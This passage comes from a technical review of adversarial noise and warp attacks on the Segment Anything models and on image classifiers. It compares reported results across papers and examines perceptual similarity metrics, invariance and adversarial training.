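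Liu and colleagues used the same 1,000 images as Lu and colleagues, and their figures for UAD and the older attacks match the earlier paper's to the second decimal place. Liu and colleagues seem to have copied those figures instead of running the attacks again. Small differences in testing may therefore affect the comparison, though they are unlikely to account for the 38-point gap on SAM-H.

Liu and colleagues also tested RGA with different parts switched on and off. In the table, "transformations" refers to the combination of random movements, averaging over scaled copies, and momentum.

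| Version of RGA | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither mosaic nor transformations | 50.0 | 71.5 | 75.2 |
| Mosaic only | 45.7 | 70.7 | 74.5 |
| Transformations only | 30.3 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Both | 26.9 | 28.3 | 31.2 |

Without the mosaic, the attack presumably just pushes the features away from the original. This did slightly more damage than UAD on SAM-B (50.0 per cent against UAD's 51.5) but less on SAM-H (75.2 against 69.0). These results fit Lu and colleagues' view that a target mainly helps the noise transfer to other models, and that a deformed copy of the picture is a good choice of target. The mosaic alone hardly improved transfer.

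The transformations alone lowered the score on SAM-H by about 42 points, and adding the mosaic as a target lowered it by only another 2. However, the target raised the share of worst-hit masks, those with an IoU of 10 per cent or less, from 36.8 to 48.8 per cent.

### Which targets work

Liu and colleagues then kept the transformations and replaced the mosaic with other targets. Mean IoU on SAM-H was 44.6 per cent with a black image, 44.2 with a white one, 42.3 with random noise and 36.9 with a randomly chosen photograph. The photograph lowered mean IoU more than the noise and the blank images did, as Lu and colleagues' account of natural images would predict. But the mosaic, which looks nothing like a photograph, lowered it further, to 31.2. Using no target also lowered mean IoU more than the photograph did, to 33.2.

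Resemblance to a natural image therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a good target. The mosaic may work better because it puts false borders through objects, as UAD's collage of shifted patches also does. Liu and colleagues didn't test a warped copy as a target, so their results don't show how UAD's target would perform with the transformations added.

A target can also be the average of several images' features. In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) used SAM's encoder to build noise, then tested it on models that other developers had adapted from SAM. Their method pushes an image's features away from the original and pulls them towards the mean features of 40 images from SA-1B. On a model that marks shadows, adding the pull raised the error rate from 6.3 to 13.2 per cent; the rate on clean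 images was 1.0 per cent. The shadow photographs differ from SAM's training images, and Qin and colleagues argue that the pull keeps the noise in a region of feature space that SAM and the adapted model share.

This supports a weaker version of Lu and colleagues' claim. Moving features towards a region that both models have learned can help noise transfer between them, but the attacker can do this without imitating a particular picture.

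### Warping the picture while computing the noise

The random movements in RGA belong to a different family of methods from UAD, although both methods move image content. DeCoWA is closely related to RGA and was introduced by Lin, Luo and colleagues in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability across Model Genus by Deformation-Constrained Warping* (2024). It applies constrained warps to the image while computing the gradients for ordinary noise.

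UAD's noise imitates a warped picture, whereas DeCoWA's noise must still work when the picture under it is warped. DeCoWA uses warped copies only to choose better noise, and the submitted image is not warped. One reason the warps may help is that a gradient computed at a single alignment partly reflects how one model responds to those exact pixel positions, while noise that works at many alignments depends less on such details.

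An attacker could in principle fit noise to a deformed target while also moving the noisy picture at every step. Lu and colleagues tried a simple version of this, with random resizing and padding, but it weakened UAD, raising the mean IoU from 51.5 to 56.7 per cent on SAM-B and from 69.0 to 71.3 on SAM-H. Momentum also raised the mean IoU on the three SAM models, although it lowered it slightly on FastSAM, from 28.8 to 27.4.

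Liu and colleagues found the opposite for random resizing. In their tests, a plain momentum attack left SAM-H at 75.4 per cent, and adding random resizing and padding lowered this to 47.8. That simple method beats UAD by more than 20 points. The two results are hard to reconcile. Resizing misaligns the noisy picture's features with those of a fixed target, which might disrupt UAD's loss, but RGA also compares transformed pictures with a fixed target, and the transformations still help it a great deal.

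### Why scores from different papers don't compare

Two of these papers report very different results for what seems to be much the same attack, a plain momentum attack that pushes features away from the original. On SAM-B, it left a mean IoU of 5.2 per cent in the tests by Xia and colleagues and 54.6 per cent in those by Liu and colleagues. When the noise was built on SAM-B and tried on SAM-H, the mean IoU was 35.0 per cent in Xia's paper and 75.4 per cent in Liu's.

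The budgets differ slightly (10/255 and 8/255), but the test method probably matters more. Liu and colleagues followed Lu and colleagues in comparing masks with the annotations. Xia and colleagues used SAM's automatic mode, which prompts the model with a grid of points and discards masks that look unreliable. Noise can therefore remove a mask by making it look unreliable, even if a user who clicked on the object would still get a usable outline.

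UAD's 51.5 per cent on SAM-B is therefore not evidence that UAD is ten times weaker than the plain attack in the paper by Xia and colleagues. The figure can be compared with results on the same images with the same kind of prompts, and in that comparison RGA is clearly stronger than UAD.

### One noise pattern for every picture

Later comparisons on SAM 2 and SAM 3 test UAD as a universal attack, which uses a single noise pattern for all images. *Vanish into Thin Air* and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) both introduce universal attacks, so they convert every older method into one to make the comparison even.

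The conversion removes much of what makes UAD distinctive, because UAD tailors its target to one picture. If a single noise pattern has to work on 1,500 pictures, each with its own deformed target, the targets will often require conflicting changes, such as moving an outline left in one picture and right in another. The noise can then capture only what the targets have in common, which may be little more than moving features away from the originals. Alternatively, the researchers may have used one target for every picture, in which case the target is not a deformed copy of most of them. Neither paper explains how it handled the targets.

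On the smallest version of SAM 2, universal UAD reduced mean IoU, averaged over three datasets, from above 76 per cent to 52.2 per cent on video and 56.6 per cent on still frames. The paper's own attack reduced it to 37.7 and 42.0 per cent when its noise was trained with clicks. A general-purpose universal attack trained the same way was about as effective as UAD, reducing mean IoU to 49.0 and 55.4 per cent.

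The paper's identical UAD scores under "point" and "box" don't show that UAD works equally well against both kinds of prompt. The labels refer to the prompts used to build the noise. UAD builds its noise without prompts, and all the tests used clicks.

Zhou and colleagues tested SAM 3 with clicks, boxes and text. They built each universal pattern on the SA-CO dataset with a budget of 10/255. The table shows mean IoU for clean images, for universal UAD and for AdvPCS, the attack they designed for SAM 3. The click and box figures are averages over three other datasets.

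| Test on SAM 3 | Clean | UAD | AdvPCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, text | 87.5 | 7.5 | 0.1 |
| Images, clicks | 73.8 | 13.1 | 0.4 |
| Images, boxes | 87.6 | 47.8 | 5.4 |
| Video, text | 68.5 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Video, clicks | 74.7 | 27.7 | 7.5 |
| Video, boxes | 83.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 |

Averaged over all tests, UAD reduced the score from 81.7 to 27.2 per cent on images and from 77.7 to 32.3 per cent on video. Of the six attacks, it was the third most effective on video and the fourth on images. The models were most robust when prompted with boxes, probably because a box marks roughly where the object ends.

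The design of SAM 3 probably explains the collapse under text prompts. A detector first estimates the probability that the named thing is in the picture, and the model multiplies this by its confidence in each candidate mask. A candidate with a confidence of 0.9 scores 0.81 if the detector's estimate is also 0.9. If noise lowers that estimate to 0.5, the score falls to 0.45, below a typical threshold of 0.5, and the model discards the mask even if its outline is perfect. Zhou and colleagues found that the three older attacks they examined, including UAD, did more damage the further they lowered the detector's confidence. The text tests also used the dataset on which the noise was built, which may have made the attack easier.

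These results show that noise can badly disturb SAM 3's features. They give little evidence of whether a deformed target helps, because the comparison includes neither the original UAD nor the same universal attack with a different target.

The effectiveness of converted attacks also depends on training time. In *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026) adapted some of the same older methods to SAM 3, though not UAD. The universal attack from *Vanish into Thin Air* lowered their accuracy measure only from 59.4 to 56.8 per cent, but it reduced mean IoU from 81.7 to 11.6 per cent in the image tests by Zhou and colleagues.

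The metrics differ, and Wang and colleagues used the smaller budget of 8/255. They also trained each pattern on 100 images with two updates per image, or 200 updates. Zhou and colleagues used 1,500 frames for 15 rounds, or 22,500 updates if each frame counts once per round. An attack that does severe damage after the longer training can do almost none after the shorter one, so UAD's rank among the converted attacks may reflect the training schedule as much as the method.

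An attacker can greatly reduce accuracy on SAM 3, too, without a target image. Wang and colleagues adapted the untargeted attack by Xia and colleagues, and it reduced accuracy to 21.8 per cent, close to the 18.7 per cent of their own method. Their method includes a term that pushes features away from those of the original image, and removing this term weakened the method more than removing any other.

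### Could it protect a picture?

Lu and colleagues intend people to apply UAD to their pictures as protection before posting them online. The paper's examples include paintings, sculptures and personal photographs.

For this purpose, an IoU of 50 per cent is a lenient standard for the thief. Suppose an object covers 100 pixels, and the model's mask also covers 100, but only 75 of them are on the object. The IoU is 75/125, or 60 per cent, so the attack counts as a failure, even though the cut-out is missing a quarter of the object and includes an equal area of background. UAD may therefore spoil more cut-outs than its success rates indicate.

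A thief can try again and needs only one good mask. Zhou and colleagues tested AdvPCS on SAM 3 video with different numbers of clicks on the same object. The mean IoU was 7.5 per cent with one click, 15.7 with two and 20.6 with four, so extra clicks restored only part of the mask. But AdvPCS is much stronger than UAD in these tests, and against UAD a thief could also draw a box or switch to SAM-H or SEEM.

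The noise must also survive any processing before the thief uses the picture. Websites commonly compress and shrink uploaded pictures, and a thief could run a denoising program. Lu and colleagues tested none of these. Shrinking can remove noise that varies from pixel to pixel. If a program halves a picture's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, noise values of +8, −8, −8 and +8 within a block cancel out, but four values of +8 average to +8. How much of UAD's noise would remain after shrinking depends on how coarse its pattern is.

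The later papers also don't show what compression, resizing or denoising would do. *Vanish into Thin Air* and Zhou and colleagues both tested "pre-processing" as a defence, but only against their own attacks, and they used artificial spatters and increased colour saturation. These changes damage a picture but aren't designed to remove faint noise. On SAM 3, they lowered the score for clean images from about 70 to 40 per cent, while the score for attacked images stayed below 15 per cent.

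A small test by Liu and colleagues resembles real use more closely. They submitted noisy pictures to Meta's online version of SAM, with the budget reduced to 4/255. RGA still spoiled the masks in the examples they show. The comparison also included UAD, and they describe most of the methods other than RGA as largely ineffective. They report no success rates for this test. Lu and colleagues found that UAD kept its lead over the older attacks at 4/255, but they tested it on models running on their own computers.

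Lu and colleagues also consider protecting pictures without noise, by having developers of segmentation models agree not to segment pictures marked as protected. They expect such an agreement to be hard to reach and enforce, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

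## What does a small feature distance say about two images?

Two images can have a small feature distance and still show different things if the network is too invariant, meaning that its features barely change when the image changes in a way that matters to a person. A network can also be too sensitive, in which case a change that a person would ignore moves its features a long way.

A direct warp attack exploits excessive sensitivity, because a slight movement of edges changes the model's answer. Simulated deformation involves both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) point out in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that the same image can count as either kind of error, depending on which image it is compared with. A UAD image shows that the encoder is too sensitive when compared with the clean original, since faint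 noise has moved the features. It also shows that the encoder is too invariant, to the extent that the noise has brought its features close to those of the deformed target, because the outlines in those two images are in different places.

### LPIPS and small shifts

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), introduced in 2018, is a feature distance fitted to human judgements. *R-LPIPS* (2023) gives it as

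d(x, x₀) = Σ_j 1/(W_j H_j) · Σ over positions of ‖φ_j(x) − φ_j(x₀)‖²

where j runs over the layers of an image classifier, W_j and H_j are the width and height of a layer's feature map, and φ_j holds the weighted features at one position. The weights come from BAPPS, a dataset in which people saw a reference image with two distorted versions and chose the version closer to the reference.

LPIPS and a plain cosine distance on an encoder's full feature map both compare features position by position. Suppose a map has four positions in a row and the reference image gives the values 1, 5, 1, 1, where the 5 marks an edge. The table compares moving the edge by one position with erasing it.

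| Change | New values | Mean squared difference | One minus cosine | Squared difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge moved | 1, 1, 5, 1 | 8 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Edge erased | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.24 | 1 |

Both position-by-position measures give a larger distance for the moved edge. Comparing averages avoids this mistake but can't detect rearrangement, so a face with its mouth and eyes swapped could score as identical to the original. In a real network, each position covers many pixels, and a small shift usually changes the values only partly.

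Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, measured how people and metrics respond to such shifts. They told participants that the two images in a pair might be shifted relative to each other, and used the answers of 30 people. With images 256 pixels wide, these participants said the two images were the same 93 per cent of the time when there was no shift, 81 per cent for a one-pixel shift, 56 per cent for two pixels and 35 per cent for three.

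Ghildyal and Liu tested the metrics by shifting both distorted images in each BAPPS sample but not the reference. The table shows the percentage of samples for which each metric then changed its choice of the closer image. One of the metrics, PIM, comes from *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) and learns from neighbouring video frames, in which objects have often moved slightly.

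| Metric | 64-pixel images, shift of 1 | 64-pixel images, shift of 3 | 256-pixel images, shift of 1 | 256-pixel images, shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 13.1 | 32.7 | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 6.8 | 9.7 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| PIM-1 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Shift-tolerant LPIPS | 3.5 | 6.8 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The last row is Ghildyal and Liu's remedy, which changes the network's architecture and needs no shifted training images. One of its main elements is a blur before any layer that discards positions. Suppose a layer keeps only the first and third of four values. From 0, 1, 0, 0 it keeps 0 and 0, but if the peak moves one place to the right, it keeps 0 and 1. A blur with weights ¼, ½, ¼ turns the two sequences into 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0 and 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. The layer now keeps 0.25 and 0.25 from the first and 0 and 0.5 from the second, so the total is the same and the peak never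 vanishes. The remedy barely reduced the metric's agreement with human choices, which on the larger images was 70.4 per cent, against 70.5 per cent for LPIPS retrained without it.

### Warping an image to change a metric's judgement

A uniform shift is a mild test, because nobody chose it to do harm. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, optimised warps against LPIPS itself. They used the 12,227 BAPPS samples in which all five human judges had chosen the same distorted image. The attack warps that image until LPIPS rates it as further from the reference than the other one. It adapts stAdv and minimises

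50 · ( s_other / (s_other + s_adv) )² + 0.05 · Σ ‖τ(u) − τ(v)‖

where s_adv and s_other are the LPIPS distances of the warped image and its rival from the reference, and the sum runs over neighbouring flow vectors.

LPIPS matched the human judgements on 11,303 samples, and the warp reversed its ranking in 4,658 of them (41 per cent). The root-mean-square change in pixel values averaged 2.4 levels out of 255. Noise was more effective, reversing 78 per cent of the rankings with a budget of about 4/255. Even changing a single pixel reversed 82 per cent, though these images were only 64 pixels wide.

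On another dataset, the warp attack reversed 88.5 per cent of LPIPS's choices at 64 by 64 pixels but only 2.4 per cent at 256 by 256. Ghildyal and Liu suspect that their settings caused the drop, which is consistent with the formula. If an image and its warp become four times as wide and high, neighbouring vectors differ by as much as before, but there are sixteen times as many pairs of neighbours, so the penalty for the same warp is sixteen times as large. Raising the first weight from 50 to 1,000 more than offsets this increase, and it lifted the success rate at the larger size to 47.8 per cent. The remaining gap may be because LPIPS is more robust on larger images, or because the optimiser needed more than its 250 iterations.

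Ghildyal and Liu then kept 2,726 warped images whose changes they couldn't see and tried them on other metrics. The warps reversed 4 per cent of SSIM's correct choices and 4 per cent of those of the shift-tolerant LPIPS, but 31 per cent of PIM-1's. Tolerance to uniform shifts evidently doesn't guarantee tolerance to local warps, which can push neighbouring edges in different directions. Nobody had optimised these warps against the shift-tolerant LPIPS, however. When Ghildyal and Liu attacked it directly with noise, they reversed 48 per cent of its choices on 256-pixel images, compared with 73 per cent for ordinary LPIPS.

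All these attacks increase the measured distance between similar images. The reverse attack, which reduces the distance between dissimilar images, is more informative about what a small distance means. Ghildyal and Liu took pairs of distorted images in which every human judge had chosen the same one as closer to the reference, and added faint noise to the other. LPIPS then rated the noisy image as closer in 60 per cent of the samples. They tried this only with noise, so it isn't known how often a warp could do the same.

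These results affect how much we can trust the LPIPS scores that papers on warp attacks report as evidence that their changes are invisible. stAdv and ADef don't use LPIPS during their search, so a low score for one of their images is fairly independent evidence. The wrinkle attack by Hu and colleagues favours low LPIPS scores during its search, so those scores are weaker evidence that its images look natural.

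### Feature distance as the limit on an attack

A feature distance d can also define the threat model, by allowing every image x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε instead of limiting pixel changes or flow vectors. In the neural perceptual threat model of Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), d is LPIPS. Ghildyal and Liu cite evidence from that work that the allowed set contains nearly all the pixel-bounded and spatial attacks tested. Some defences train against this threat model because one limit could cover both noise and warps.

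The limit excludes some warps that nobody would notice, because LPIPS is too sensitive to them. It also includes some images that a person would call different, because LPIPS is too invariant to the changes between them. A defender who trains a model to ignore every change within the limit therefore trains it to ignore those differences too.

### Changing the object without changing the output

In an invariance-based adversarial example, the correct label changes but the model's output stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues built such examples with an invertible network, one whose input can be recovered exactly from its final features. Their network uses 1,000 of those features as the logits for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The remaining features don't affect the classification, but they are needed to reconstruct the image.

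The construction joins the logits of one photograph to the ignored features of another and runs the network backwards. The result looks like the second photograph but has exactly the logits of the first. The network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate of 29.5 per cent on ImageNet, against 30.4 per cent for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues got roughly the same effect on ResNet-152, which isn't invertible, by using gradients to match another image's logits, much as Sabour and colleagues had matched features.

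High accuracy doesn't rule this out. In a synthetic test, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a point in 100 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the researchers could still move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its prediction. They argue that the usual training loss rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the classes in its training data, but not for using the remaining evidence.

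These pictures show that images with almost any visible content can have identical logits. They were not made by warping, so they don't show how large a warp can be while barely changing an encoder's features. The distance also depends on the layer. If it covered all the features of the invertible network, a distance of zero would mean the images were identical.

### How robustness can cause invariance

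Training a model to ignore small changes can make it too invariant. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) considers the closest image to x that belongs to another class, at a distance ε*. A model that gives the same answer for every change to x up to a budget ε > ε* must mislabel that image. If ε is smaller than ε*, the model may still mislabel images of the same class as x that lie further away than ε. No single budget prevents both errors if the distance measure rates some harmless changes as larger than a change of class.

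Pixel distance can be large between digits that look alike and small between digits that look different. Sliding a black stroke by one pixel is harmless, but it changes some pixels by the full range of 1.0 and so exceeds any smaller budget. With a budget of 0.4, an attacker can fade an old stroke from 1 to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the white background, which can be enough to turn one digit into another. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every black-and-white digit into the same flat grey image, so no classifier can label them all correctly.

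Tramèr and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST. Their program takes a digit, searches the other classes for the closest image after small rotations and shifts, and uses that image to alter the original within the budget. They counted an attack as successful if more than 70 per cent of human labellers agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 21 of 100 digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. People who made the changes by hand succeeded on 88 at 0.4.

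One of the models was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer for 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. Its answers matched the human labellers' on 60 per cent of the automatic examples and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. The guarantee held, but it caused the errors because it covered changes that made the old label wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) likewise reports that classifiers trained to resist bounded noise were more vulnerable to such examples than undefended classifiers.

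The budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are about 10 and 13 times the budget of 8/255 commonly used for photographs, and noise of 8/255 rarely changes what a photograph shows. Tramèr and colleagues reply that the trade-off will also appear in photographs once models can withstand larger changes.

A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. They call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. With such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every image by its nearest example. The proof covers any distance, including LPIPS. But alignment is a very high standard, since a distance can be useful without placing two 3s in different handwriting close together. A defence against small warps needs only a region around each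 image that contains its slightly warped versions and no image of another class.

### Warps that keep features typical

How a warp affects features depends on its form as well as its size. *Constructive Distortion* (Dalal, Vashishtha and colleagues, 2025) uses a warp called AttWarp to help vision-language models read small details. AttWarp sums the model's attention map for a question along each column and row, then sizes each column and row in proportion to its total. If four columns have attention 1, 1, 1 and 5, the last grows from a quarter of the image's width to five eighths. Horizontal and vertical lines stay straight because pixels in the same column move sideways together and pixels in the same row move up or down together. AttWarp raised LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in photographs from 49.3 to 58.1 per cent.

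Dalal and colleagues also checked whether the warped images still had typical CLIP features. They computed the mean and spread of the features of 12,000 training images from GQA, a question-answering dataset, and measured how far other images' features lay from that mean in units of the spread (the Mahalanobis distance). Two other measures, FID and KID, compare groups of images, and lower values mean the groups are more similar.

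| Images compared with the training set | Most common Mahalanobis distance | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test images | about 29 | 56.6 | 19.3 |
| AttWarp | about 29 | 49.8 | 31.5 |
| Warp that bends rows and columns | about 37 | 73.9 | 174.9 |

A distance of 29 is unremarkable because a typical sample from an n-dimensional normal distribution lies about √n from the mean, and CLIP's features have hundreds of dimensions. The bending warp moved the images as a group away from the training images on all three measures, while AttWarp left them close. The AttWarp images are even closer to the training set than the unaltered test images are by FID, though not by KID.

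These figures compare populations of images, so they are weak evidence about any single picture. Swapping each test photograph for another from the same set would leave the group's features exactly as typical as before, even though each picture would show something else. The features of AttWarp's images could therefore be far from those of their originals. The model's better answers show that the warp does change what the model extracts from the images.

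### A recent metric and its blind directions

*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) introduced the Jacobian Lens Distance, a feature distance that is not fitted to human judgements. It uses DINOv2-S, an encoder that divides an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. After the first of the encoder's twelve blocks, each patch has 384 features. The method calculates how strongly the encoder's final output responds to small changes in these features, using the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives. It then averages JᵀJ over patches and images and keeps the 64 feature directions that most affect the output.

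Suppose a patch has two features. A unit change in the first moves the output by 10, and a unit change in the second moves it by 0.1. The average of JᵀJ then has 100 and 0.01 on its diagonal. A lens with one direction keeps the first feature and drops the second, so the lens part of the distance is zero if only the second feature changes. The full metric adds half the cosine distance between the two final outputs, which can reflect some of the changes the lens drops.

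The metric works well on ordinary distortions such as blur, noise and compression. In 90.0 per cent of 699,534 comparisons between two distorted versions of a picture, the version that people preferred was also closer to the original by this metric. But each patch contains 588 colour values and the lens keeps only 64 directions, so at least 89 per cent of the possible directions of pixel change have no first-order effect on the lens distance.

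Saini and colleagues used these blind directions to construct near-metamers, images that differ but score as close. They compared the near-metamers with random noise of equal strength on eight pictures, and the two metrics gave conflicting results. The near-metamers had 1.23 times the lens distance of the noise but 14.5 times its LPIPS distance. Changes designed to maximise the lens distance had 134 times the lens distance of the noise but only 1.23 times its LPIPS distance.

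All these changes were faint, typically about 2.5 levels out of 255, so the near-metamers don't show that the metric misses large changes of shape. The metric can also overstate the difference between two images when content has moved, because it relies on the images being aligned. In a comparison designed to expose its weaknesses, it gave too high a distance to a picture in which a patch had moved.

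### What a bound on feature distance guarantees

A small Euclidean distance between two images' features limits how much the same network's later outputs can differ. SAM's decoder receives only the image features and the prompt, so two images with identical features get the same mask from the same prompt. If a score is a weighted sum of the features with weights w, a change of length δ in the features changes the score by at most ‖w‖ · δ. Cosine distance gives a weaker guarantee because it ignores length. The features (1, 1) and (3, 3) have a cosine distance of 0, but a later layer that adds the two numbers and subtracts 3 outputs −1 for the first and 3 for the second.

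To conclude anything about shape, one would need to know how little the features can move when the shape changes. Let D be the size of the smallest warp that turns one image into the other, and suppose that two constants satisfied

m · D ≤ feature distance ≤ L · D

for all the warps in question. A network with a large L is too sensitive, and one with m close to zero is too invariant. A feature distance of at most ε then limits the warp to ε/m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.05 per pixel, the warp could be no larger than 2 pixels, but with m = 0 it could be any size. Training a model to resist small changes tends to lower L, which does nothing to keep m above zero. None of the experiments described here establishes a positive m for an encoder.

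Without such a constant, a small feature distance is statistical evidence that two images are similar. This evidence is good for images that nobody has optimised to have a small feature distance. It is much weaker for UAD, which optimises its target to have both a small feature distance and different shapes.

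## Does robustness to pixel-bounded noise protect against warps?

Training a classifier to withstand pixel-bounded noise usually gives it some protection against warps, but the amount depends heavily on the attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested a noise-trained network that classified 51 per cent of images correctly under one warp attack and 6 per cent under another. Results from older tests vary even more, and in one of them noise training made a network much more vulnerable to small shifts.

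This question applies only to direct warp attacks, since UAD is itself pixel-bounded. Training on pixel-bounded noise doesn't include the large changes in pixel values that a warp causes at sharp edges, so any protection against warps is a side effect.

### Two early tests

Xiao and colleagues tested stAdv on networks defended by three kinds of adversarial training. Two kinds used noise computed in a single gradient step, and the third used PGD. The noise budget was 0.3 of the full range on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. stAdv produced the chosen wrong label in 28 to 50 per cent of cases on MNIST and 30 to 49 per cent on CIFAR-10, while two noise attacks succeeded in at most 9 per cent on MNIST and 23 per cent on CIFAR-10.

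stAdv had succeeded almost every time on undefended networks, so noise training seemed to stop at least half of the warps. PGD, the strongest of the three training methods, gave no consistent advantage. On one MNIST network, stAdv succeeded in 48.4 per cent of cases after PGD training and 32.6 per cent after single-step training. On another, the figures were 28.1 and 30.4 per cent.

Alaifari and colleagues got a much better result for noise training. They trained two MNIST networks on PGD noise of up to 0.3, trained fresh copies on ADef's warps, and attacked all four with both PGD and ADef. The table shows each attack's success rate in per cent.

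| Network | Trained on | PGD success | ADef success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | PGD noise | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| MNIST-A | ADef warps | 100 | 54.2 |
| MNIST-B | PGD noise | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| MNIST-B | ADef warps | 100 | 45.1 |

Without adversarial training, ADef succeeded on more than 99 per cent of digits. Training on noise therefore protected these networks against warps better than training on warps did, and the warp-trained networks had no protection against noise of this size. After looking at how large the warps had to be, Alaifari and colleagues considered only the noise-trained MNIST-A truly robust to ADef. They also said the comparison needed to be repeated on ImageNet.

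### Why the results differ

ADef had the easier task, because any wrong digit counted as a success, but it also had a 3-pixel limit that stAdv did not. Some of stAdv's successful warps might have exceeded that limit.

Xiao and colleagues also don't make clear whether they built new warps against the defended networks or reused warps built against undefended ones. Their noise results suggest reuse. On CIFAR-10, their noise attacks succeeded against PGD-trained networks 14 to 23 per cent of the time. When Dai and colleagues built noise with the same budget against a PGD-trained network, the network misclassified 49 per cent of images, compared with 14 per cent without noise. Part of the gap may arise because Xiao and colleagues aimed for one particular wrong label.

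An attack looks much weaker than it is when it reuses warps built on other networks. Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with Elastic, a smoothed version of stAdv. A noise-trained Swin-small, a transformer classifier, correctly classified 71 per cent of unaltered photographs. Warps built on three other networks reduced its accuracy to 56 to 57 per cent, while warps built on the network itself reduced it to 18 per cent.

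Xiao and colleagues saw a similar effect with blurring as a defence. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a 3-by-3 square restored the correct label for 59 to 80 per cent of warped digits and 45 to 50 per cent of warped CIFAR-10 images. When they optimised the warps again with the blur included in the network, stAdv's success rate returned to nearly 100 per cent. If they did reuse warps against the noise-trained networks, those networks were probably more vulnerable than the 28 to 50 per cent suggests.

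The networks trained on ADef probably did poorly more because of how ADef generates training images than because of anything inherent to warps. PGD keeps raising the loss within its noise budget, so the network trains on difficult images. ADef stops as soon as the classifier errs, so its images have barely crossed the boundary between two classes. Training can correct those images by moving the boundary slightly, but a slightly larger warp will then cross it again.

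MNIST may also favour noise training because the noise used on it covers larger movements than the noise used on photographs. At an edge where brightness changes by the full range over one pixel, a budget of 0.3 allows 0.3 pixel of movement. A budget of 8/255 allows about 0.06 pixel at a fairly sharp edge in a photograph.

### Comparing a hard limit with a penalty

The success rates for noise and warps in stAdv's tests aren't comparable. A noise attack fails if it finds no noise within its pixel bound that fools the network. stAdv penalises rough warps but sets no limit on roughness, so against a more robust network the optimiser may settle on a rougher warp, which still counts as a success.

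Suppose the target's logit is 6 below the highest, and the penalty weight is 0.05, as in stAdv's main experiments. If a warp with a roughness of 40 closes the gap, it adds 2 to the loss and removes 6, so the loss is lower than for the unchanged image. On a more robust network, closing the gap might take a roughness of 100, which adds 5, and the warp would still lower the loss. At a roughness of 140 the penalty is 7, so the unchanged image has the lower loss and the attack fails. The roughness at which the attack starts to fail has nothing to do with what a person would notice.

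The attack's success also depends on the scale of the logits. If training divided every logit by ten without changing any answer, the gap would shrink from 6 to 0.6. The penalty on the first warp would still be 2, so the attack would fail even though the network is no more robust than before. A penalty can therefore make a network look weaker or stronger than it is. A hard limit avoids this problem, at least with PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient.

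Even when both attacks have hard limits, there is no natural way to equate pixels of movement with levels of brightness. One could match the limits by how much the attacks change the pixels, how visible they are or how difficult they are to defend against, and each choice would give a different answer. It is safer to compare two networks under the same warp attack, one with noise training and one without.

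### Rotations and shifts

*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, by Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, makes this comparison for a much simpler kind of warp. The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to about 10 per cent of its width in each direction, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels for ImageNet. These changes are large, since a 30-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels, but a person can still recognise the object.

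Three numbers fully describe the warp, two for the shift and one for the angle. An attacker can therefore try a grid of 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations and keep any that causes an error. Engstrom and colleagues compared this grid search with choosing the most damaging of ten random warps and with running 200 steps of gradient search from a random start. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent.

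| Network | Unaltered | Gradient search | Ten random tries | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, noise-trained | 98.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, noise-trained | 80.2 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Gradient search was the weakest attack in every row, even though it needs full access to the network and the other two need only its outputs. It also misleadingly showed noise training helping slightly on MNIST and doing great harm on CIFAR-10, when under the stronger grid search it did great harm on MNIST and helped slightly on CIFAR-10.

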